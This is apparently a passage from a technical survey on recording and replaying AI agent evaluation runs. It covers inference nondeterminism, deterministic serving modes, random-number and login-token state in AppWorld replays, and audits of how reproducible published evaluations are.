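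Returning a near match is the worst choice for checking a verdict. If the record contains a lookup of order 1841 and the agent now asks for order 1481, a tolerant matcher could return the wrong customer's purchase. The agent might then issue a plausible refund, and the replay would end without an error. The agrepl roadmap lists fuzzy or AI-based request matching, which could help a developer get past a trivial change in wording. But an evaluator would need to see every substitution, so returning an error with the closest recording attached is simpler and safer.

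### How much of the path has to match

Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels of comparison, which this table applies to the refund agent.

| Level | What the comparison uses | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The outcome | One run grants the refund and the other refuses it. |
| Set of tools | Which tools appear | One run skips the order lookup. |
| Order | Tool names in sequence, with repeats | One run refunds first and looks up the order afterwards. |
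| Arguments | The sequence and the inputs | One run refunds 300 dollars instead of 30. |
| Returned values | The sequence, inputs and results | The lookup returns a different price. |

Among the four levels that concern tools, two runs that agree at one level also agree at every level above it in the table. For example, two runs with the same sequence of tools must have the same set of tools. The final decision is separate, because an agent can make the same calls in both runs and reach different conclusions.

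Khatchadourian measured the first three levels in 2,957 recorded executions of two made-up financial tasks. One task was to investigate suspicious transactions, and the other was to deal with errors in financial data. These were repeated live runs in which the model answered afresh each time, so they show variation that serving stored responses would remove. The measure is the share of cases in which all trials agree:

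U_φ = (1/|Q|) Σ 1{φ(R_q1) = … = φ(R_qk)},

where the sum runs over the cases *q* in the set *Q*, R_qi is the record of trial *i*, and φ reduces a record to the level under comparison. The term 1{…} equals 1 if all *k* trials of a case agree and 0 otherwise.

On the data-error task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every trial for 84 percent of cases. It used the same set of tools in every trial for 56 percent and the same sequence for 26 percent. In one case, about a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three trials but called the tool that escalates a problem to a human only in the first, a difference that comparing the decisions alone would not show.

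An agent can also repeat its tool path and still change its decision. On the transaction task, the open model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence in 92 percent of cases and its decision in 86 percent. In three cases, the decision changed even though the sequence stayed the same. Khatchadourian couldn't measure the two fullest levels because the logs did not consistently include arguments and results.

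The number of trials also affects these percentages. If an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, three independent trials will all agree about 73 percent of the time, and eight about 43 percent. The study used three trials per case for hosted models and eight for models on local machines, so the test was harder for the local models.

The Granite 3.3 configuration, a text-only baseline, scored 100 percent agreement on both tool sets and tool sequences because it made no tool calls. In other studies, an empty path might mean that the agent rightly decided it needed no tools, or that the recorder failed. Comparing two empty lists can't distinguish these cases, so the record needs to show whether tools were available and whether the recorder was working. It should also distinguish missing data from an observed absence of calls.

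A less strict comparison can be more informative. In Liu and Lu's replays of 71 failed runs, matches rise from 42 to 66 if the rule ignores printed output and compares only the database changes and the verdict. Most mismatches in printed output came from the expiry times of login tokens. Ignoring these differences is reasonable when archived code fixes the agent's later actions, but a live agent might read the changed text and act differently.

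A coding agent's path allows a more direct check, because much of it consists of file edits and shell commands that someone can repeat. An edit criterion requires that applying all the recorded edits to the code as it was just before the session produces exactly the files the agent committed. A command criterion requires that rerunning every shell command word for word in the same directory produces exactly the same output. If a run meets both criteria, its execution is reproducible, although the model's choices come from the record.

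The two criteria detect different problems. If the edits don't produce the committed files, the record is incomplete or false, or a person also changed the code. If a command prints different output, that output depended on something the record left out, such as an installed package or a network service. The command criterion is easy to fail for trivial reasons, because a test program that prints its running time will rarely give identical output twice, even when every test has the same result.

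### What redaction takes away

A recording that can answer every request contains whatever the agent saw, including customers' names and addresses and perhaps passwords. Chawla and Koul therefore remove sensitive values before Chronicle writes anything to disk. This is safer than cleaning the files later, but nobody can recover the removed values if a replay needs them.

Some data can be left out of a recording without affecting the replay. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes recordings that omit the headers carrying the user's access keys. The replay doesn't need the keys because it never contacts the provider.

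Replacing a secret with a placeholder can prevent matching if the secret is part of the match key. A stored request containing a placeholder will never match a new request containing the customer's real email address. The documentation for dream_http_client, a library for making web requests, recommends cleaning each request before computing its key, so that stored and new requests are changed in the same way. This fixes the mismatch, but if every email address becomes the same placeholder, lookups for two different customers get the same key, and the replay may return one customer's details for the other. Giving each customer a separate, consistent placeholder avoids this.

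Removing part of a response can change the replay. Suppose the shop's code compares the last four digits of the customer's card with the digits on the order. If the recorder has blanked either set, the comparison fails and the replay takes another branch, although the agent's code hasn't changed. Replacing a whole response with a hash is worse because it leaves the replay with no response to serve. NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tool results at its ordinary recording levels, so, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes, it can't serve those results later.

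NovaFabric keeps the full content of model calls and MCP results at every level because its replay depends on them. Its secret scanner looks for known patterns and misses passwords, several kinds of access token, and personal data in general. The report recommends treating the software as a system that stores prompts. A team can add a separate step to mask personal data, but this carries the same risk to later replays.

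Published collections of agent runs show both ends of this trade-off. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) accompanies a release of 10,056 sessions with 241,674 model calls. The files keep complete messages, tool definitions and settings, so others can resend the same requests word for word. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes 393 published sessions from people who agreed to have their use of a coding agent recorded. Those files omit the prompts, source code, tool arguments and tool results, and represent each input as a chain of hashes, one for every 64 tokens. Engineers can use them to reproduce the load that agents put on a server, including how much text successive requests share, but not to replay what an agent did.

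## State outside the transcript that changes the result

The transcript of the refund run doesn't show how busy the model's server was, what state the tools' random-number generator was in, or which login token the refund tool was using. Each can change what happens when someone repeats the run.

### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The serving software then picks one. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, but the text can still vary between runs because the scores can differ slightly.

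Results can differ because computers round numbers, so doing the same arithmetic in a different order can change the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer can't keep the 0.1 next to such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another test, summing the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

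A model's scores come from many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is not the usual cause of differences between runs, although it is a common explanation. One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time, and the computation that produces the scores normally has no step in which the finishing order matters. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports run-to-run differences in some models that store their weights as integers, and describes how cores can race to add to the same place in memory.

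The batch size is usually what changes. A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together, and its software divides up the sums according to how many requests there are. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row arrives alone, two processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it arrives with three other rows, there is enough work to keep both processors busy without splitting a row, so one of them adds the whole row from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums are mathematically equal, but their last digits can differ on a GPU.

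The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the shop could send the same refund prompt at noon and at midnight and get slightly different token scores. Usually the text stays the same. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, the small difference may change which one scores higher. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two replies can differ from that point on.

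A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output. Above temperature zero, the software uses random numbers to choose among the likely tokens, and a seed makes it draw the same numbers again. The same numbers can still select a different token if the scores have shifted. A request can also change position in the batch between steps, so its random numbers have to move with it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tie each sequence of random numbers to its request.

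### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. Someone who saved one of these replies and sent the prompt again would have, on average, less than an 8 percent chance of getting the same text.

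All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a grader checking his birthplace should pass either one, even though a text comparison would show a difference.

The team then switched to batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

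The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it isn't a general rate. Scores can vary too. Zhao and colleagues cite tests by Atıl and colleagues, who ran hosted models repeatedly under settings that should have been deterministic and found a gap of up to 70 percent between the best and worst task outcomes available across the runs.

Agents make exact regeneration harder because one changed reply alters every later prompt. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried to regenerate recorded customer-service conversations through a hosted model, with the same seed and a temperature of 1. In 52 of 56 calls, the conversation had already diverged from the recording, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced its original reply. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls reproduced their original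 replies bit for bit. The researchers can't say why the hosted model behaved differently, but the provider may have ignored the seed.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two widely used open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes that aim to remove these differences. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels its version a beta. The feature supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the page lists models from more than a dozen families that have passed testing.

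Zhao and colleagues write the guarantee that such a system should give as

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′).

*Y* is the text the model produces for prompt *x* and seed *s*. *C* is the set of other requests on the server, *p* is the request's place in the batch, and *a* is the order in which requests arrived. Under the equation, changing *C*, *p* or *a* must not change the text, provided that the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same.

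Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored intermediate results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Reuse is common with agents, which resend the conversation so far at every step. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these choices change the scores. They made 784 comparisons for each model and setup on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, counting a match only if every bit of every score agreed. In the totals below, which combine their four kinds of test, FA3 and Triton are two ways of computing attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

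| Serving setup | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

The deterministic modes worked well on Llama, apart from one SGLang setup, but on Gemma 3 each failed at least once in every kind of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so an evaluation team should check its own model before relying on the deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to FA3, which chose its method partly based on the length of the longest text in the batch. A mismatch in this table means the scores differed somewhere, though the chosen token may still have been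 the same.

Vosti, a serving program by Qin and colleagues, fixes its choice of kernels when it starts. With that choice fixed, a computer-checked proof shows that any stored result it reuses equals what a fresh computation would have given, and a separate checker shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order. The proofs assume that the GPU and its compiler work correctly. They also don't establish that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic.

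Deterministic serving is slower. Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 26 seconds by default, 55 with its first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74 percent on much larger models.

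CoRun, an alternative to batch-invariant kernels, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates replies in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. This suits an evaluation that runs hundreds of tasks at once. With a single active request, nearly all the work goes into dummy entries, and CoRun becomes slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch has more than 64 places. The determinism tests were short, covering at most eight tokens for each of 32 prompts per model.

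When a team shares a server with paying customers, its need for determinism can slow the customers' requests too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. The paper's method instead generates all text in the ordinary way. For requests that need determinism, it periodically checks the text with a fixed-size computation and redoes any part that fails.

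Few of these guarantees hold on different hardware. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another deterministic method, treats each type of GPU as a separate deployment, and does the same for a pair of A6000 cards sharing a model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that outputs can change with the number of GPUs sharing a model, even at temperature zero.

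More precise arithmetic reduces divergence between runs but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that 32-bit numbers largely prevent the divergence that the usual 16-bit formats allow. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three types of GPU still computed different scores in 32-bit arithmetic. The tokens agreed most of the time only because the differences were usually too small to change them. The kernels introduced in that paper gave bit-identical results on three generations of GPU for a model's linear layers, which are a large part of the computation but not all of it.

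In practice, getting the same bits requires the same setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* got identical results after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the attention method, the number format and its kernels, and the number of GPUs sharing the model. A freeze record that gives only a model name and "vLLM" omits most of these details.

### Storing outputs and generating them again

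A 1,000-token reply takes up a few kilobytes, so an evaluation team has little reason not to save every model output. For a hosted model, saved outputs are the only dependable way to replay a run exactly.

Regenerating outputs makes sense if someone doubts that the model produced the saved text, or wants to know how the agent behaves now. To get the exact text back, the team needs the model's weights, the original setup and, in most cases, a deterministic mode that was already on during the original run. Turning the mode on later makes new replies match one another, but they may not match the old one. In the Feynman experiment, for example, a reply saved from the default server could have been any of 80 different replies.

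Deterministic serving can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the shop restores the same seed, database and other state each time, an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of ordinary attempts will pass every time or fail every time. Ten passes would then give no more evidence about its success rate than one. To estimate that rate, the shop has to use different seeds at a temperature above zero and save the output of every attempt.

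### Replaying 71 failed runs in AppWorld

Even when every model reply is saved, a replay may have to run the tools again, and their state can be hard to restore. Liu and Lu's AppWorld replays isolate this problem because they involve no live model.

The archive held 147 runs of an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, of which 76 had passed and 71 had failed. Liu and Lu replayed each failed run twice under each of two methods of controlling randomness, using a fresh process each time, for a total of 284 attempts. The "seed-once" replay used the archive's declared settings, including a random seed of 123. The "reseeded" replay also reset the random number generator to 123 immediately before every recorded interaction. Liu and Lu present the reseeding as an experimental change and don't claim that the original software did the same.

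Three checks compared each replay with the archive. The output check covered everything the agent's code had printed, ignoring only line endings and surrounding spaces. The database check compared 12 files of recorded changes byte for byte, using copies saved before the grader ran. The verdict check compared the pass-or-fail result and how many tests passed and failed, but not which tests they were. A run counted as a match only if both attempts matched.

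| What had to match | Seed-once: match / differ / unknown | Reseeded: match / differ / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 / 29 / 0 | 68 / 2 / 1 |
| The same three, ignoring the wording of error messages | 42 / 29 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 1 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 / 4 / 1 | 70 / 0 / 1 |
| Verdict alone | 70 / 0 / 1 | 70 / 0 / 1 |

Reseeding adds 26 matches under the strictest rule, four without the output check, and none when only the verdict is compared. Reporting only the last row would suggest that the two methods restore the runs equally well. That row is also a weak test because all 71 runs had failed, so a match means only that a run failed again with the same test counts.

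Login-token expiry times caused 25 of the 29 differences in the seed-once replay. When Liu and Lu let the archived code continue, 24 of these 25 runs ended with the right database changes and verdict. The other four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict, but the simulated phone app's final tables differed in more than row order. The affected tables included users, text messages and password-reset codes.

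Logins account for much of the pattern. All 41 runs with at most one login matched in both replays. Of the 30 runs with two or more, one matched in the seed-once replay and 27 in the reseeded replay. Runs with many logins also tended to be longer and use more apps, so the number of logins alone may not explain the gap.

One run appears as unknown because its replays never finished. The run had 99 interactions, and four further attempts with a ten-minute limit got through 84, 84, 91 and 91 of them. The seed-once replay had already printed different text by then, so the run fails any rule that includes printed output and appears as a difference in the first two rows. It appears as unknown in the other two rows because the replay never reached a final database state. The reseeded replay had shown no difference when the time limit stopped it, so the run is unknown under every rule rather than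 a failure of the replay method.

### The same call and reply, but different data

One of the 71 runs passed all three checks under both methods. It had 65 interactions, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps, and the final table rows also matched. But the two replays left Python's random-number generator in different states.

Liu and Lu then added one instruction to the end of each replay, asking the simulated Spotify to send a password-reset code to a particular email address. The address and the reply, which reported success, were the same in both replays. The database rows differed because the app had used the random-number generator to create the code. This difference appeared in both repetitions, and giving the generators the same seed just before the instruction removed it both times.

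Either code would work, so neither replay had gone wrong in any way a customer would notice. But if the archived agent's next step was to type in the code from the original email, a replay that had generated a different code would reject it, and the run would fail at a step that had originally worked.

Resetting the original random seed may not be enough to make a restored run match the original. A random number generator's next output depends on how many numbers it has already produced, so the restored run also needs to start from the same position in the sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which tools can fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points and continued from each using a fixed script instead of a model.

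The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence. Copies restored from the same snapshot, in processes with the same seed, behaved identically to one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original continuation at 9 points when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and at 20 points when 20 percent did, because the copies restarted the sequence while the original was partway through it. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference.

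Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the error by comparing the copies with a separate run that had never gone through a snapshot. Comparing the snapshots only with each other would have missed it. So would comparing grades, which never changed because the script retried each failed call until it worked. State rebuilt by executing the recorded steps from the start, with the original seed, also matched the separate run at all 24 points. Rebuilding takes longer than loading a snapshot, but nobody has to know in advance that the generator's position matters. Tasks must run one at a time, however. The benchmark's own software runs several in parallel, all drawing from one random sequence, so their timing could change which task gets which number.

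### When logging out cancels another token

Login tokens caused a different problem in the same AppWorld run. A token is a signed piece of text that an app issues at login and the agent presents with later requests. AppWorld's login code uses the random-number generator to choose each token's expiry time. The reseeded replay reset the generator to the same state before every interaction, and the task's clock did not advance, so all 20 logins produced the same token. The seed-once replay produced 20 different tokens. The original logs contain a single token, as in the reseeded replay. The output check couldn't detect the difference because the agent had printed only the first token.

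Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the agent's current token, then used the first token to read data and add a playlist. In the seed-once replay, the two tokens differed, so the first still worked and the app added the playlist. In the reseeded replay, they were the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app rejected both requests.

To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu changed which token the program logged out with. When both replays logged out with the first token, the app refused the later requests in both replays, and this happened in both repetitions of the test. When both replays logged out with a different token, the app accepted the requests in both, but only one repetition of that test finished because an infrastructure fault stopped the other.

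AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so copying the database would not restore it. Recording only that the agent was logged in is not enough either, because in this case the replay also needed to preserve which logins had shared a token.

The refund tool's credentials can also change the result. If the shop uses a test credential that never expires, the replay may issue a refund that the original system refused. If it keeps the original credential, the tool may no longer be able to log in. A test payment system can accept a substitute credential and still reproduce the original's permissions and expiry, along with any logout that happened during the run.

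### A database export taken after grading

A database check can give the wrong result if it runs too late. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after AppWorld's grader had run in the same process, matches fell from 42 to 35 in the seed-once replay and from 68 to 58 in the reseeded one, even though the replays themselves had not changed.

The grader opens its own databases to compare the agent's work with the starting state. This points some of the program's shared table definitions at the starting databases. The export function uses the same definitions, so in each affected run it saved one app's changes from the wrong database. The agent's data was still intact, and Liu and Lu found no evidence that the grade was wrong.

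Keeping a direct reference to the agent's databases before grading, and saving from that reference afterwards, fixed the export. All ten affected runs in the reseeded replay then twice matched the archive on all 12 files. It would be simpler to save a copy before grading or to run the grader in a separate process.

Restoring a database can fail in much the same way. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp put saved database files back into a newer version of AppWorld, the program kept using copies it had already loaded into memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original. After they cleared the copies in memory, all 25 test restorations matched.

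### Choosing what to save

Liu and Lu describe a simple case in which missing state affects only certain commands. They built two copies of a small simulated file system, one complete and one that didn't record which folder the agent was working in. Both passed a check of the visible files. They then gave each copy the same command to create a file. The complete copy created it in the agent's working folder, and the other created it in the top-level folder. The omission wouldn't have mattered if the command had given the file's full path.

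The shop therefore has to decide what it will run before it decides what to save. To mark the saved refunds table again, it needs the table and the evaluator, but not login tokens or random numbers. To run the refund tool again with the recorded order number, it also needs the orders database, a working credential and a clock set to a time within the returns period. If a live model takes over after the lookup, it may call a tool that the original run never used, and that tool may depend on state the shop didn't save. In that case, it makes sense to save more state than the recorded run needed, or to rebuild the state by executing the run from its first step.

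The failures above suggest saving the following:

- Every model output, because a default server gave 80 different replies to one prompt at temperature zero. Anyone who plans to regenerate the text also needs the details of the serving setup, since different GPUs compute different scores.
- The position of every random-number generator, as well as its seed. Without it, restored snapshots departed from the original run at up to 20 of 24 points, and an identical request created a different password-reset code.
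- Login tokens, including which logins shared one and which tokens the system had cancelled. Otherwise a logout can block a later request in one replay and leave it working in another.
- The clock. AppWorld's tokens contain expiry times, and resetting the random-number generator reproduced them only because the task's clock stood still.
- The database contents before grading, from the copy that the tools are actually using. An export after grading turned ten matching runs into apparent mismatches.
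- Private tool settings such as the current folder, which sent a new file to the wrong place even though all the visible files had matched.

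## Judging beforehand whether a run can be replayed

Suppose the shop saves everything on that list and sends it to the second company in one folder. Before running anything, the company can check the folder for each item a replay would need. This check can reveal materials that are missing or belong to a different run, but it can't show that a replay would match the original run.

Public code is enough to run an evaluation today. To replay a result from last year, someone also needs the outputs that produced it and a way to connect them with the published number, so the check is worth making even when both code and logs are public. Qin and Tong examined how often one large public collection supplies both the outputs and that connection.

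### A census of 124 evaluations

Inspect Evals is a community collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, the UK AISI framework. Qin and Tong froze it at one commit, a saved point in its version history, and found 129 candidate evaluations. They kept 124, leaving out AgentDojo, which they had already audited, and four that download at least one required file whose contents can change without notice. OSWorld, one of the four, downloads a set of fonts this way.

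Researchers checked 124 evaluations for enough saved evidence to recompute a past claim, such as which of two models scored higher, without running a model. They searched each evaluation's repository, paper, official documentation and the files these linked to. They found enough for 14 evaluations. For each of the other 110, they stopped at the first missing item, recorded it and named the least material that would let the analysis continue.

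Seven of the 110 came from a random draw of ten evaluations, which Qin and Tong report separately. The table gives the reasons for the other 103, each with an invented example from the refund agent.

| First missing requirement | Evaluations | What it would look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Source files and outputs that demonstrably belong together | 47 | The shop has transcripts but can't tell which version of the agent produced them. |
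| Comparative observations | 35 | The shop says its agent beat a rival but kept only the two total scores. |
| Judge trace | 9 | A language model marked the replies for empathy, and nobody saved its decisions. |
| A shared type of result | 4 | One agent has a pass or fail, and the other has a score out of ten. |
| A shared target | 4 | One measure counts correct refunds, and the other counts polite replies. |
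| A rule for missing results | 2 | One agent crashed halfway, and no rule covers the tasks it never reached. |
| A single claim to check | 1 | The report makes several claims, and choosing the main one takes guesswork. |
| Final state | 1 | The check reads the refunds table, and nobody saved the table. |

These counts depend on the order of the checks. Qin and Tong checked the requirements in a fixed order, beginning with whether the source files could be tied to the claim, and the table counts only each evaluation's first failure. Some of the 47 evaluations may also lack outputs or judge decisions, so the true numbers with those gaps could be well above 35 and 9.

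The material missing for a replay is often small. MMIU tests models on 11,698 questions about sets of images. Its dataset of about 25.5 gigabytes is public, but the models' answers, which would fit in a far smaller file, are not. MMMU has 847 multiple-choice questions and 53 open ones that a judge model marks. Without the judge's decisions on those 53, nobody can recompute the result.

The documentation for InterCode CTF, a set of 78 hacking exercises, gives total scores for two models and reports that a run with a third, Gemini, stopped after 42 exercises. Counting the other 36 as failures would invent results, and leaving them out would mean comparing the models on different exercises. Qin and Tong say that a table listing the result of each exercise, with the unfinished ones marked, would be enough to continue.

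Running these evaluations again would produce new evidence without filling the gaps in the old. A total that matched the published one wouldn't show which questions the earlier run got right. If the totals differed, nobody could tell whether the published number was wrong or the model had changed. Qin and Tong therefore kept counting all 110 evaluations as stopped.

The figure of 14 is too high if the aim is to execute a run again. The evidence for all three evaluations that succeeded in the random draw was a published summary table. One of them, BBEH, has 23 tasks and a public dataset, and each rounded task score fits only one whole number of correct answers, so a reader can recover the original counts. Another, TheAgentCompany, had 34 rows of rounded task results but no raw model outputs in its public files, so a reader can check the comparison's arithmetic but can't replay the runs behind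 it. The paper's separate audit of AgentDojo shows that even complete evidence may support more than one ranking.

Qin and Tong also tested their checking program on five complete records, deleting one kind of evidence at a time. The program stopped at the expected point in all 20 cases. This confirms that the program follows its rules, but someone could still disagree with the rules.

The 110 stops make up 89 percent of this collection at one commit, and Qin and Tong say the census is not an estimate for the whole field. It also doesn't describe the collection's current form, because new contributions have been kept in their authors' own repositories since 8 May 2026. Some of the missing files may exist in private storage. A stop reflects what the public record contains, so a good benchmark can have one.

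### What Inspect keeps

The framework can record most of what the census found missing. Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates, according to its documentation page *Log Files*. By default, the log is a compressed binary file (.eval), typically an eighth the size of the alternative, a text file (.json). The same tools can read both formats.

Inspect's log file reference lists fields for the model name and generation settings, the versions of installed packages, the scorers, and the code commit. For each test item, the log can hold the input, the target answer, the messages, the events, the scores, any errors that led to a retry, and any switch to a fallback model. If someone later corrects a score, the log keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. This matters in a replay because a rescored result may match the original score but not the corrected one.

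Evaluators still have to publish the log. By default, Inspect saves it in a folder on the machine that ran the test, so a team can release its code and a headline score without releasing the log.

The default settings also leave gaps. Unless the user asks for every call, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and any that fail. It marks the code as "dirty" if there were uncommitted changes, but doesn't record what they were. The log stores some state from the end of each item, but a replay with live tools needs the state from the beginning.

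An Inspect command exports a run's settings to a file that the user can pass back to Inspect to "reproduce the run", in the documentation's words. This starts a new run with the old settings and calls the model again. It is convenient for a live rerun, but it can't recover unsaved answers from the original run.

### Six conditions for one decision

The census assesses whether someone could recompute a published claim. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, asks whether someone could rerun a single decision by an agent with one circumstance changed. At the shop, that might mean refusing the agent permission to issue the refund and seeing what it does instead. Such a run tests a new situation, so it isn't a strict replay, but it has to start from the same restored state.

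Solozobov's probe is a program designed to check the record against six conditions without running the agent. The table applies these conditions to the refund run and shows what an Inspect log would add.

| Condition | What the shop would need | What an Inspect log would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The dated version that decided on the refund | The model name, which may be an alias |
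| Full context of the decision | The complaint, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the result of the order lookup | The messages and events, with every raw request only if the shop turns that on |
| Control of randomness | The seed and sampling settings, or a statement of how far a hosted model's answers vary | The generation settings |
| What a monitor saw | The exact text given to any program that screens refunds for fraud | The monitor's configuration, if the shop uses Inspect's experimental monitors |
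| Permissions and policy | The agent's refund limit and the returns policy in force that day | The approval policy for tools, if the shop set one |
| Environment and side effects | The orders and refunds tables from before the run, and a test payment system | The type and configuration of the isolated environment where tools run |

The materials the shop first offered the second company cover the model version and most of the context, but they don't include a seed, the agent's refund limit or a test payment system. The shop has no fraud monitor, so the fourth condition doesn't apply, and this should be noted in the record. Solozobov's scheme has no way yet to mark an item as not applicable, so it would count this one as missing.

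Some of these gaps matter more than others. Without a seed, the shop could still run the decision again, but it would see only one of several answers the model might give. Without a test payment system, it could safely replay the run only as far as the refund call. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the shop cannot rerun the decision, whatever other evidence it has, though it could still rescore the saved refunds table.

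The probe's design allows for such differences by returning one of three verdicts (possible, degraded or impossible) and a list of the unmet conditions. A missing seed would plausibly make the refund replay degraded, and a withdrawn model would make it impossible.

Solozobov scored four traces, and none met the conditions. Three were real records: a donated coding session, a web-research run with a marker's verdict, and an Inspect log. The fourth was an artificial example written to show what a well-recorded run looks like.

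This result is weaker than it sounds because the released program doesn't yet check all six conditions. It looks for an exact model version, notes about policy and altered replays, and a reference that leads back to the original run. It doesn't test the context, the randomness, the monitor's view or the environment. It also never rates the policy notes higher than "partial", so no trace could have passed that check.

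None of the real traces had any policy or replay notes, and none identified an exact model version. But the Inspect log came from a mock model, which runs offline in place of a real one, so there was no provider's version to identify. The other two came from public datasets, and, as Solozobov points out, nobody had prepared them as evidence for a release. Four traces are enough to demonstrate the program, but we can learn little from them about how often real evaluations would fail it.

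### Grading a log and choosing where to cut it

A run can also be replayable from some points and not from others, so Nakajima grades the log as a whole and then assesses every point where a replay could begin. Each of the five grades includes the uses of the grades above it in the table.

| Grade | Evidence in the log | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Some readable trace or result | Reading what happened |
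| Envelope | A faithful record of how the run was called and how it ended | Playing back the recorded output, or starting again from before the call |
| Boundary | Complete requests and results for outside actions, and a clean reconstruction | Running the code again with recorded results |
| Checkpointed | A saved checkpoint as well | Resuming from the checkpoint |
| Native | Proof that the run used a runtime with its own replay support | Replaying, branching and comparing runs in that runtime |

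A program works out the grade from the evidence, so labelling a log "native" doesn't give it that grade. If somebody adds a record of a known hazard to a log graded "boundary", its grade drops to "envelope".

Nakajima graded 5,540 logs from Synthetic Players, a public archive of simulated experiments run on ActiveGraph. All received the lowest grade, "observed". Yet the archive includes its own verification program, which successfully checked 4,919 of the runs. The proof of that check is stored outside the logs, and the grade is based only on what the logs contain. A low grade can therefore mean that the evidence is stored elsewhere.

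Nakajima then assessed every cut, or possible replay boundary, in the logs. A log with *n* events has *n* + 1 cuts, one before the first event and one after each event. Together, the logs contain 311,756 events and 317,296 cuts.

Someone could almost certainly rebuild the recorded state at each of these cuts, because a deterministic program that applies the same events in the same order always produces the same state. The rebuild covers only the facts in the log, so it doesn't restore an outside database.

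Continuing the run from the cut is harder:

- At 160,076 cuts, about half, the run could continue without conditions. All of these come before the run's first model request.
- At 120,969 cuts, it could continue only if the earlier model replies came from the record, with no repeated calls.
- At 36,251 cuts, it could not continue, because the cut separated a model request from its reply. In 24 of these cases the run had ended with an unanswered request.

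The refund run shows where the three results come from. Its log would have 11 events, the complaint plus a request and a response for each of five exchanges, which gives 12 cuts. The run could continue freely from the two cuts before the first model request. It could continue from the five that follow a response if the earlier responses came from the record. The other five fall inside an exchange, and the worst of them separates the refund request from its result. The payment system may already have paid the customer, but the log up to that point doesn't record whether it did, so a replay that sends the request again might pay twice.

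The share of unusable cuts depends on how often a run makes external calls. The share is 11 percent in the archive and would be 42 percent in the refund run, so neither figure is a general failure rate. The practical rule is to put the boundary after a complete exchange.

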